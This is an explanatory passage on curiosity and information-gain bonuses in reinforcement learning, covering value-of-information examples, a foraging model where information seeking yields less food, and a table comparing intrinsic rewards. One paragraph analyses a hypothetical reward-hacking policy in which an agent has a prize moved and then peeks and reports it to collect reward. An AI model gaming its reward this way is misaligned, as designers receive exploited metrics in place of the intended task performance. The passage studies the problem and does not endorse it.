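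A wrong model can also give the agent a reason to watch the noisy TV again. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the static spells out where the prize is, a look that would settle the question is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, more than the agent loses by looking. With a sound model, the agent drops the idea after one blank result. If its model lets it blame every failure on the code being longer than expected, it could keep watching for a long time.

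An agent can rarely calculate exactly what information is worth, and looking only one step ahead can undervalue it. Suppose there are two notes, each red or blue with equal chance, and a prize is behind the left door if the colours match and the right door if they don't. Reading one note leaves the odds at 50–50, so it is worth nothing alone, but reading both is worth 3, a gain of 5 minus 2 for the reading. A planner that looks only one step ahead reads neither. A bonus for information about anything unknown would give it 1 bit for the first note, so it would start reading.

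The main practical case for curiosity bonuses is that common reinforcement learning algorithms don't account for the value of information. Lidayan and colleagues point this out and treat the bonus as a correction. They measure how far an agent falls short of the best possible learner by adding up, over all its steps, the gap in value between the best action and the one it chose. A bonus helps to the extent that it closes those gaps, but it may also widen them. Metoyer found that agents with a free button for satisfying their needs rarely learned the task, although the best policy under the same reward would have solved it.

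Finally, the theorem takes the task reward as given. Suppose the designers give a reward of 10 for each report of the prize in a new place. Having the prize moved, peeking and reporting then earns 9 per round, so hiding and revealing is the best policy even without a curiosity bonus. Good's theorem still holds, but it now implies that information about how to exploit the reward is valuable too. An agent that values information for its uses therefore avoids these tricks only to the extent that its task reward doesn't reward them.

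### When knowing more means eating less

*Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model* (Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas, 2018) compares seeking information with seeking food directly. In the model, a creature lives on a ring of places with a food source that moves. At each step the source moves one place left or one place right, each with probability x between 1/4 and 1/3, or stays where it is. The creature can jump to any place, and on landing it learns its exact distance from the source but not the direction.

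Suppose a creature has just located a moving food source. If it maximises information, it jumps to the place next to the source. Its distance from the source will be 0, 1 or 2, depending on how the source moved, so it always knows where the source is. A creature that goes to the likeliest place jumps onto the source's last position. It is more likely to land on the food, but if the distance turns out to be 1, it doesn't know which way the source went. A hybrid creature jumps onto the source's last position when it is certain of that position, and otherwise seeks information.

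The team derived formulas for how often each creature is at each distance from the source. These give the following shares of steps on which the creature lands exactly on the food:

| Creature | Uncertainty after each look, at x = 0.30 | x = 0.26 | x = 0.30 | x = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises information | 0 bits | 26.0% | 30.0% | 33.0% |
| Hybrid | 0.38 bits | 36.0% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| Goes to the likeliest place | 0.60 bits | 34.7% | 32.6% | 30.9% |

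The information-seeking creature knows the most at all three values of x but eats the least at two of them. If only an exact landing counts, the hybrid eats most when x is below about 0.275, and the information seeker eats most only when x is above about 0.317. Agarwala and colleagues found the same order when food also spread to nearby places, for several different spreads, though one choice of food amounts they give breaks the pattern. The information seeker can know more and still eat less because the best place to look from is next to the best place to eat. It gives up food each time it looks, and the information measure doesn't count that loss.

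The information seeker's win at high x is partly luck. It always stands one step from where the source was, so it eats more when the source moves more, even though the food is then harder to predict. The comparison also leaves out the best long-run policy, which would weigh food now against knowledge for later and do at least as well as all three creatures. The results show that information is an unreliable stand-in for food, but they don't show that it is usually a bad one. Agarwala and colleagues cite earlier work in which a strategy that sought information found the source of a smell faster, on average, than one that moved toward higher concentrations.

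### Rewards that pass up the useful fact

The alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues, described at the start, shows the opposite failure, in which the agent passes up information that it could have used. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, while skipping the inspection leaves a colourful display running. They worked out the best policies for many rewards, some on this machine and others in small environments where one action reveals an unknown bit:

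| Reward | Chance that a best policy takes the informative action |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 0 |
| Count bonus, over 64 steps or more | 0 |
| Empowerment (influence over a later observation) | 0 |
| Variety of states visited | 0 |
| Maximum occupancy, with equal weights on varied actions and varied states | 1/3 |
| Diversity of skills | At most 1/2 |
| Information gain, with discounting | 1 |
| Information gain, without discounting | Anything from 0 to 1 |

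The rows come from different environments, so they can't be used to rank the rewards. The last row shows a weakness of information gain in the limit. An agent that skips the inspection eventually collects the same 2 bits by waiting to see whether the alarm rings, so without discounting, the reward gives it no reason to find out sooner.

How much task reward an agent loses by skipping the inspection depends on the deadline. Suppose it wins 10 for saying correctly whether the alarm will ever ring. Inspecting guarantees the 10, while an agent that skips inspection and has to answer at once expects 5. Under the probabilities in the example, it expects about 9.4 after listening for three alarm signals and 9.995 after ten, so a patient agent loses almost nothing on average. But its worst case doesn't improve, because it can't tell an alarm that will first ring after the deadline from one that will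 never ring.

Viteri and colleagues measure evidence instead of task reward, in environments they built for the purpose. No one has measured how often an agent that maximises one of these rewards would miss a useful free fact in environments that weren't designed to show such misses.
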